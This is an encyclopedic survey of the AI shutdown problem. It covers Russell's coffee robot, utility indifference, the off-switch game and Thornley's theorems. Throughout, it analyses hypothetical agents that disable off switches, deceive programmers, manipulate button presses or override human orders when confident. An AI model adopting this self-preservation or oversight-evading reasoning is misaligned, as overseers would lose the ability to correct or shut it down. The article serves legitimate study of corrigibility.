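# The shutdown problem: Russell's coffee robot, the off-switch game and Thornley's theorems

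## Why a coffee-fetching robot would guard its off switch, and the attempt to make it indifferent

In AI safety, the shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable AI agent that shuts down when its operators tell it to, neither blocks nor provokes that instruction, and otherwise does its job well. Alan Turing suggested that people could keep control of intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. In the best-known illustration of the problem, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this option may not be available, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

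A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to predict the consequences of events, it will predict that failure. Disabling the switch removes this way of failing, so it becomes part of the robot's plan, just as finding the coffee shop is. Nobody has to program a survival instinct. Russell says the same of a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a 2020 lecture, Russell took the robot's reasoning one step further and had it taser all the other customers at Starbucks.

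In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their likely results. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose the robot's utility function gives 1 to any outcome with coffee and 0 to the rest, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and disabling it has an expected utility of 1. Saying that the robot "wants" to stay on is shorthand for this comparison. Staying on is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues only because it helps with its other goals.

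### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, disputed the argument with Russell in a 2019 Facebook thread, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an opinion piece saying that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, which Russell called "a simple mathematical observation."

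LeCun first objected that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has brought the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. This is true of a robot whose only goal is to fetch one cup, and Russell did not respond to the point separately. But a bystander might need the switch during the trip, and the objection does not apply to open-ended goals such as making money on the stock market, the example another participant had used to open the thread.

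LeCun's other arguments were about engineering. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguard terms, he wrote, and rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding terms later. He also thought that any machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built solely to neutralise the first would beat it. Russell replied that people give powerful systems the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, and Russell took this as an example of a company putting the wrong objective into a platform that reaches billions of people. LeCun considered it ordinary maintenance, since the company had corrected bad side effects when they came up.

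Zador doubted that attacking people would be optimal, since people retaliate. He said a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

Russell and LeCun disagreed less about the mathematics than their tone suggests. Russell's result concerns an agent with a fixed objective that includes only coffee. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build such machines would give them moronic objectives. They disagree about whether people can repair the objective afterwards. LeCun's mechanism for adding new terms assumes that the machine will let its operators use it. But an agent that maximises its present objective has the same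 reason to resist a new objective as to guard its off switch, because either change would lead to less of what it now maximises.

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that the debaters should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given some range of objectives the agent might have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered a similar question in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires has no general bias towards self-preservation, only limited biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and keeping more choices open for later. He observes that an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to spend time hoarding resources or improving itself. His result weakens sweeping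 forecasts about agents whose goals are unknown, but it doesn't change the case of the coffee robot, whose goal is known and which would fail to achieve it if switched off.

### Corrigibility and the button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the wider property in *Corrigibility*. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. It at least tolerates attempts to alter it or shut it down, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves these properties in any new agents it builds. They studied shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a simple model of the other forms, and did not expect anyone to use their formulas directly in a real machine.

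They also considered safeguard terms like those LeCun later recommended, and thought them generally unsatisfactory. If the utility function penalizes deceiving the programmers, but the agent still does better when they hold a false belief, it has a reason to search for ways of producing that belief that fall outside the function's definition of deception. They thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The aim should instead be an agent with no incentive to resist.

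An agent with a shutdown button must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Soares and colleagues add that any subagents and successors must also shut down when the button is pressed. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, divides the task into finding a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk" and finding a way to join it to the agent's ordinary utility function.

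The first half is harder than it sounds. An agent could satisfy a careless definition of shutdown while a hidden copy pursues the old goal, or it could take over all the matter in the universe to make sure that the original stays off. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent halfway through constructing a building should do. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Most of the formal work assumes a satisfactory shutdown function and concentrates on the joining.

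### Balancing the two outcomes

The obvious off switch, a routine in the agent's code that halts everything when a button is pressed, fails if the agent can rewrite itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* illustrates this with code that searches for ways to produce paperclips, to which a programmer adds a shutdown function. The search still ranks plans by paperclips, so deleting the function ranks well because a halted agent makes fewer of them. The agent may also hide the deletion. Arbital calls such code reflectively inconsistent, meaning that the agent's goal gives it a reason to change the code. For an off switch to last, shutting down when the button is pressed has to be part of what the agent maximises.

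The compound utility function is meant to address this. Its normal function scores worlds in which nobody presses the button, and its suspend function scores worlds in which somebody does, ranking a quiet shutdown highest. An agent that maximises the compound function has a reason to keep its shutdown routine, and even to write one if the programmers forgot, but it also has a new reason to interfere with the button.

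Suppose the best outcome open to the agent is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent expects 6. It would get 10 if it ruled out a press, so it would give up as much as 4 in value to do that, whether by lying to the programmers or by locking the door. If the outcome after a press is instead worth 15, the agent expects 12.5. It would get 15 by making the press certain, so it would give up as much as 2.5 to do that. Soares and colleagues proved both results in their model. The second implies that an agent that values shutdown too highly and cannot reach the button itself may deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it.

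Setting the two values equal removes both incentives, but only while they stay equal. If an agent that starts out balanced then wins the lottery, it can achieve more by running than by stopping, so it again has a reason to guard the switch. Theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, discussed later, show how general this problem is. The balance therefore has to adjust automatically as the agent's prospects change.

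Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gave the first method for making an AI indifferent to being shut off. He imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. Ordinarily, the AI would have to seize the explosives or the person before defecting. If it valued an explosion as highly as a successful defection, it would most likely skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, and the detonator would still work. Armstrong's method groups possible worlds that share a history up to some critical event. Within each group, it adds a constant to the utility of every world where the event happens, so that their average utility matches that of the worlds where it doesn't. Adding the same constant throughout a branch doesn't change which action ranks highest within it, so the AI's goals are otherwise unchanged, and nobody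 needs to understand them to use the method.

In the example with 10 and 2, the correction, which Arbital writes as θ (theta), is the difference between the best normal outcome and the best suspended one:

θ = 10 − 2 = 8

The outcome with a press is now worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as the outcome without one. The agent therefore expects 10 whatever the probability of a press, and has no reason to change that probability. Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a shutdown button. They proved that the agent shuts down when it observes a press, and that it will accept no loss to its normal goal, however small, merely to make a press more or less likely.

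Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found that this method gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown routine working. θ subtracts the value of the best suspended outcome, so it rises as that outcome gets worse. If the agent wrecks its shutdown routine and the best suspended outcome falls from 2 to −90, θ becomes 10 − (−90) = 100, and the pressed branch is still worth −90 + 100 = 10. If scrapping the routine also saves a little computing time and raises the normal outcome to 10.01, both branches rise to 10.01 and the agent scraps it. Arbital also describes an agent that does not include these recalculations of θ in its forecasts. That agent disapproves of its own later versions, because they will use a different θ, and its choices are inconsistent over time.

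Soares and colleagues illustrate the flaw with an agent that writes the software for a construction project's heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it will make no extra effort to do so, however low the suspend function scores runaway machines, because the correction fully offsets the low score. Armstrong had himself warned that self-improvement might undermine indifference and that great care would be necessary.

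A second fault is that the agent plans as if it believed nobody would ever press the button. The pressed branch is always worth the same to it as the unpressed one, so it judges its plans by the unpressed worlds alone. Soares and colleagues let it watch a fair coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a tiny arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays up only if the coin lands heads, so it expects 10, even though the coin's odds haven't changed. Soares and colleagues suspected that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might stop the agent from managing the news like this. They thought the first fault was harder to fix, because indifference works by compensating the agent for losses after a press.

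Arbital's entry also considers a version without θ. The agent gives the normal function a fixed weight of, say, 0.75 and the suspend function 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. It then gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, and wrecking the shutdown routine once again counts against its expected score, because the fall from 2 to −90, weighted by a quarter, lowers that score by 23. But the problem with luck remains. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of striking Earth, which the normal function rates as a disaster. The agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing if and only if the asteroid strikes. There is then no strike in the worlds where the button isn't pressed, and those worlds carry three quarters of the weight. The agent therefore calculates a 25 per cent chance of a strike, although the asteroid's course hasn't changed. In the same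 way, the agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing unless it wins, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of the jackpot.

### Other designs, and a doubt about the aim

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the agent treat the button's state as set from outside, so that it would gain nothing by tying the button to the asteroid. Arbital records a suspicion that such an agent would misbehave because it would give the actual world a probability near zero. Arbital also reports that Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that certain systems that learn by trial and error from rewards are "interruptible", meaning that interruptions do not teach them to avoid the button. These systems are safe because they cannot conceive of an interruption, and that reason does not apply to an agent that understands what shutdown does to its goals.

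The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have defended the opposite of indifference, an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. Their proposal has to address the agent's incentive to do harm so that someone will press the off switch. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) returns to the agent that neglects its own shutdown routine. It adds a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key elements, with a proof that covers a large set of "non-hostile" environments.

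Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that indifference and interruptibility don't ensure that an agent is honest or that its successors are obedient. He replaces the balance with a ranking of five utility functions. Deference to the human comes first, followed by keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task itself. He proves that if the weights on these functions are far enough apart, the agent in a one-round game always waits for the human's decision, because no gain on the task can make up for a loss higher in the ranking.

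A commenter on Arbital's entry on indifference had understood corrigibility to matter because it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knows how to model. Utility indifference, the commenter objected, treats some of the symptoms but does not address that humility, "no matter how well it works out". The criticism is fair, because an agent with balanced utilities leaves the button alone only because two sums are equal, and it could still be perfectly certain of a mistaken goal. The commenter thought it more natural to build either an agent with a principled uncertainty about what is right, which is close to the idea behind Russell's own solution, or one that adopts its users' preferences about when to shut it down. Soares and colleagues had described much the same ideal in 2015, a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, but they worked on incentives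 because they were "not even close" to being able to formalise such an agent.

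## The off-switch game: a robot that is unsure what people want

Russell's own solution is a machine whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, but which doesn't know what those preferences are and has to learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out how such a machine would treat its off switch.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by telling the human what it proposes to do and waiting for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot and the human receive the same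 payoff.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is zero or more, and presses the switch if U is negative. A robot that defers therefore receives U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the larger of U and 0, or max(U, 0). If it doesn't defer, it has to choose on its present information between acting, which has an expected utility of E[U], and switching off, which is worth 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as either alternative:

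E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision might then prevent a mistake, whether the robot would otherwise have acted or switched itself off. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this result against Thornley's theorems.

The proof works only if the human decides based on U. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, the expected value of deferring would fall between those of acting and switching off, so the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to utility indifference, where the agent gains nothing from leaving the switch alone. In their game, the robot benefits from the switch because a press is evidence about U.

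They point out that this is an instance of a theorem about the value of information: a decision-maker who can learn something for free before choosing never expects to do worse by learning it. Here the human's answer reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the robot needs to know. Much AI research ignores uncertainty about the objective, with good reason: an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were maximising the average of the possible rewards. That condition fails when a human controls the off switch, because the robot can learn about its reward from the human's decision.

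Deferring has no advantage once the robot is certain of U. If it knows that U is 10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the incentive to defer grows as the curve widens and shrinks as its centre moves away from zero.

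### The hotel example and the case for uncertainty

Russell illustrates the game in *Human Compatible* with a hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the example in detail. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and Rob gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

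The switch is worth 8 to Rob, the difference between 18 and 10, so Rob would give up as much as 8 to keep it working. An agent with balanced utilities would give up nothing. Rob also has no reason to provoke a press, because a press that had nothing to do with the hotel would only lose Alice some good bookings. Even a little doubt can be enough to make Rob ask. If the possible values run from −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, but booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

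Russell calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems", because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too. His case for uncertainty follows from his argument, in his dispute with LeCun, that people keep giving powerful systems the wrong objectives. Rob's designers had to give it the aim of satisfying Alice, leave it unsure how to do that, and have it treat her choices as evidence, but they didn't have to know what she thinks of hotels. Rob then accepts being switched off for much the same reason that Alice switches it off, which is that it was about to do something she doesn't want. Within the game, making Rob more intelligent gives it no new reason to get round the switch, because its own goal makes it defer.

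### A human who makes mistakes

People do not always know what is good for them, or say so when they do. As an illustration, suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability p, however much or little the hotel is worth to her. Rob then keeps only a share 1 − p of the 18 it would have gained from good bookings. It also makes some of the bad bookings, which come up 40 per cent of the time and cost 20 on average, so they take off another 8p. The value of deferring is

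18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p

This is more than 10 only if p is below 8/26, or about 0.31, so Rob will still ask Alice even if she is wrong three times in ten.

A more confident Rob tolerates far fewer errors. Neth calculated that the Rob who is 90 per cent sure stops deferring once Alice's error rate exceeds about 1.2 per cent. In the notation above, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41p, and booking is worth 40. This Rob would overrule someone whose answers are right 98 per cent of the time. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, there is a degree of confidence at which Rob stops deferring.

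The errors could come from a noisy microphone that turns "yes" into "no", which engineers might fix. But people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves about it, and misreport it for strategic reasons. Neth doubts that designers could train an assistant to ignore all this, because an assistant that understood human psychology so poorly would be bad at much of its work.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already looked at error-prone humans, with a more forgiving kind of error. Their human errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin toss. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

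Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which her probability of approving rises with U, so it measures how well her decisions track what is good for her. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot will defer if it is unsure of U and faces a sensible human. If it is fairly sure of U and the human is erratic, it instead acts without asking when it expects the action to be good, and switches itself off when it expects harm.

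They think this is sometimes the right behaviour. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch. But C and S are the robot's estimates, so nothing in the formula separates a toddler from a competent adult whom the robot has wrongly judged unreliable.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot more uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. They modelled a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence exactly. Adding uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but, past that point, made it worse at its job, and its performance fell more steeply when it had eight possible actions than when it had one.

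Neth also finds a gap in the comparison with the value of information. The theorem applies to a decision-maker who is free to ignore what it hears, but a robot that defers hands over the decision. If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, the confident Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer, since it will book the hotel whatever she says. It does lose a little by being bound by her answer, so it may listen to her and then ignore her.

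### What the robot can learn without the switch

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn about U from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks any of three utility functions could be the right one, and that people left to themselves would do fairly well by whichever is right. It starts to act on the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first was wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best compromise between those two scores 40 under either, and that people working without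 the AI would score 60 under the true one. The AI should then let itself be shut down, even if it is much better than people at achieving its aims.

But it can also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is true, and then maximise that function itself, for a score of perhaps 95. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

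Arbital considers whether the designers could make the AI believe that it cannot learn the true utility function by watching people. That would also remove its reason for deferring to them, which was that their behaviour reflects that function. Uncertainty that no evidence could settle doesn't help either, because the AI would maximise the average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had been sure of that average all along. The result depends on the utility function that the AI would hold after seeing all the evidence. If that function is wrong, the AI protects it just as the coffee robot protects its one goal, and it also resists any attempt to correct the way it learns.

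There is a good reply to this. If the AI's prior (the probabilities it starts with) gives some weight to what people really want, the AI avoids shutdown only because it expects to do better by people's own standards than they would do without it. If it is right, shutting it down would be a mistake. If it is wrong, something else must be at fault, such as a bug, which would threaten almost any design, or a competitive market in which developers favoured systems that act effectively over systems with accurate beliefs. Fully updated deference would then be a mixture of familiar problems, not a special weakness of Russell's approach.

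This reply assumes away the critics' main worry. Many of them doubt that anyone can specify a learning procedure that would arrive at the right values even with unlimited data, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of what people want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They hoped that corrigibility would protect people if the procedure was faulty. An off switch that the AI respects only when the procedure is sound doesn't offer that protection. Uncertainty could still be useful for some time if AI systems still have much more they can learn, or if the science of human preferences improves as quickly as the machines do.

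### A sign error

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how small the fault could be. The off-switch game comes from a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine infers from a human's behaviour the reward it is supposed to maximise. In Carey's games the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that the robot doesn't know. The robot treats the human's orders as evidence about that fact, as Russell recommends. But in one game out of ten a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

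Both numbers are larger than 1 and larger than the 0 it would get for shutting down, so no order could change the faulty robot's decision, however carefully it updates on what it hears. It therefore ignores an order to shut down, and half of the faulty cases end in the loss of 50. This happens in 5 per cent of all games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the human could gain in the rest. Carey says a wrong prior would do the same damage with only trivial changes to the example.

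Carey compares this robot with one that designers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can order the hard-coded robot to take the safe action first and shut it down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This fails if a faulty robot finds a route that avoids the point where the order could reach it. A large reward for shutting down stops the faulty robot, but it also makes a sound one shut down. Under a simple version of utility indifference, the outcome depends on whether the detour leaves the robot slightly worse or better off.

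A shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so Carey thinks it shouldn't depend on a flawless prior and reward function. He would prefer a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system and that the system has some incentive to keep. He thinks such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL, but leaves the design open. Neth makes a related complaint. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify the right objective, but if whether Rob defers depends on its prior, they have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

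### Private information

Even with a sound prior and a perfectly rational human, the robot may not defer if it knows things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a human and an AI assistant have the same payoffs, but each sees only part of the situation. Russell also co-authored this paper.

In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one that is. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

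| Human's system | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where she expects an average of −1 from running the code, and agrees on version 2.0, where she expects 2. This policy is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since the worst that can happen is a loss of 1, and asks only about modern code, which could crash her computer. That policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, more than any other, so the best possible assistant in this game sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

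Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant always asks. If she can see the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The extra digit makes possible a more profitable division of labour that involves less asking. Garber and colleagues found that taking information away from the assistant, or letting it send the human a few more messages, can also make it defer less. But if it can tell her everything it has seen, there is always a best policy in which it defers every time.

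Garber and colleagues argue that these assistants may do harm by avoiding shutdown, even though they maximise the human's payoff, because the payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They do not know how often examples like theirs arise in practice. One of their general results is that if the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is always a best policy in which it never defers to her. This is more worrying than the examples because it covers the kind of system that prompted the shutdown problem. It is also close to what Arbital predicted of an AI that has learned all it can.

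### Robots that reason differently

The results so far assume that the robot maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for new evidence. Neth doubts that real AI agents will do either reliably. Without these assumptions, a robot may prefer to avoid even free information.

Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to the worst case. Such an agent may refuse free evidence because it gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence is misleading. Agents that lack precise probabilities can also prefer not to know. Designers could avoid building such machines, but many people are cautious about risk and ambiguity and might want their machines to be cautious too.

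Conditionalization is hard to guarantee for a different reason. Computing it, even approximately, is intractable in general. An advanced AI would also know that it is a physical system whose updating could malfunction. Neth argues that if an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, then in some situations it maximises expected utility by turning down free information.

Neth sees no good reason to think that failures to defer would be very rare, as a defender might still claim, given how often people send misleading signals about what they want. Neth also thinks that even one failure could be too many if its effects are irreversible. One example, from Russell's book, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and knows that people sometimes misreport their preferences may go ahead without asking anyone.

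## Thornley's three theorems, and whether they describe real agents

Balancing a robot's utilities protects its off switch only while two sums stay equal, and making the robot deferential works only while people can still tell it something useful. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) traced the difficulty to a few conditions on an agent's preferences, most of which look harmless. His three theorems suggest that a useful agent meeting these conditions will often try to control whether its shutdown button is pressed, even when it has to give something up to do so.

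### Describing an agent by its preferences

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, described as a sequence of world states and actions. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories, each with the probability the agent assigns to it. These probabilities are the agent's beliefs, so they may be wrong.

Thornley presents his own solution in a second paper with almost the same title, *The Shutdown Problem*. There he defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered both. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone choosing between two envelopes with three dollar bills in each is indifferent, and one more dollar in either envelope would settle the choice. Someone choosing between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown may have a preferential gap, which means they have no preference and would still have none if one of the salaries went up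 by a dollar.

An agent's preferences are complete, or have no gaps, if for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent that maximises expected utility always has complete preferences, because it ranks lotteries by assigning each a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### From preferring an outcome to interfering with the button

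The First Theorem concerns an agent with three actions. Leave keeps the button under people's control, Prevent lowers the probability of a press, and Cause raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent puts the chance of a press at 50 per cent after Leave, 10 per cent after Prevent and 90 per cent after Cause. Whichever action the agent takes, a press shuts it down at once, and without a press it carries on with the same prospects.

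Thornley proved that if the agent prefers the outcome without a press, it will reliably choose Prevent, and if it prefers the outcome with a press, it will reliably choose Cause. The proof uses six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do or get at the next step and uses that prediction to choose now.
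- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y if and only if it also prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it does not mind having interfered. It may care a great deal whether somebody presses the button, but if two trajectories differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause, it is indifferent between them.

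The proof relies on the outcome without a press being the same after Prevent as after Leave, except for what the agent did. The agent is indifferent to that difference, so each action gives it the same two outcomes at different odds. If it prefers the outcome without a press, Better Chances implies that it prefers a 90 per cent chance of that outcome to a 50 or 10 per cent chance, so it chooses Prevent. If it prefers the outcome with a press, it chooses Cause for the same reason.

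Because Better Chances holds in both directions, an agent with no preference between the two outcomes has no preference among the three actions either. The question is then whether a useful agent could lack that preference in most situations it meets.

### Agents that can tell good work from bad

The Second Theorem applies to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Option Set Independence. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X over Y, and it prefers Y over anything worse than X. This is because completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, and indifference ends when either option improves even slightly.

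Thornley applies this to an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be useful, the agent must generally prefer more facts to fewer when comparing trajectories of the same length. Suppose it could discover zero to five facts before either an early or a late shutdown. That gives 36 pairs of one short trajectory and one long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a long trajectory with three facts to that short one, and that short one to a long trajectory with one fact. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one. Since there are six short trajectories, it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

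Whenever the button decides between the two outcomes in one of those 30 pairs, the agent has a reason to interfere, by the First Theorem. Soares and colleagues found a narrower form of this problem in balanced utilities, where a lucky event such as a lottery win improves one side of a tie. Thornley admits that the example is too tidy, since a useful agent only needs to prefer more facts most of the time. The mathematics is elementary and does not establish how often a real agent would face such a choice, but it does show that careful tuning cannot produce an agent with complete preferences that both cares about the quality of its work and never minds when it stops.

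### Patience and the price of control

The First Theorem assumes that interfering with the button takes no resources. In practice, it would take time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its job. Thornley's Third Theorem shows why there is little reason to expect this to make a busy agent leave the button alone.

Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for one more step in which it discovers nothing. Writing each trajectory as the number of facts discovered at each step before shutdown, its preferences are:

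⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ is better than ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩

⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is exactly as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩

so ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ is better than ⟨50, shutdown⟩

The agent would give up all 50 facts at the first step to avoid being shut down at the second. To prevent shutdown, it would therefore use all the resources that would have produced those facts.

The general proof does not need the assumption about the empty step. It compares carrying on at some point with shutting down at that point. Completeness guarantees that the agent likes one of these options at least as much as the other. If it likes carrying on at least as much, it will sacrifice something earlier to carry on with better results later. If it likes shutting down at least as much, it will sacrifice something earlier to be shut down and avoid a worse continuation. The more patient the agent, the larger the sacrifice it will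 accept.

Designers could make an agent impatient by giving it less reward for later results. Thornley finds this promising, but every degree of impatience makes the agent less useful, and even a minimally patient agent will sometimes make a sacrifice to control the button. Designers would have to ensure that interfering with the button always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

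Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than the results of Soares and colleagues, because his conditions are weaker than expected utility maximisation. They also specify when an incentive leads to action, and they show two trade-offs, since an agent becomes harder to keep shutdownable as it becomes more discriminating or more patient.

### Which condition to give up

To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley therefore examines each condition, asking whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help.

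Several of the conditions are poor candidates for an agent to violate. An agent that broke Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and one that broke Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Armstrong's correction breaks Option Set Independence. In the example with outcomes worth 10 and 2, the correction makes shutdown as good as the outcome worth 10. If a new option worth 12 becomes available, the correction rises, and the agent ranks shutdown above the option worth 10. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise but cites the faults Soares and colleagues found in it.

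The most natural candidate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Designers could train an agent to be averse to interfering with the button by punishing it whenever it did so. Thornley worried that this aversion might be too narrow, because there are many ways to stop people from pressing a button, including misleading arguments and promises, and no simple formula covers them all. An agent trained against some of these methods might learn to avoid only those, and the Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would make sacrifices to find others. He also worried that the aversion might be too weak, holding throughout training but giving way when the agent met an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility, so he concluded that a trained aversion could be at most part of the solution.

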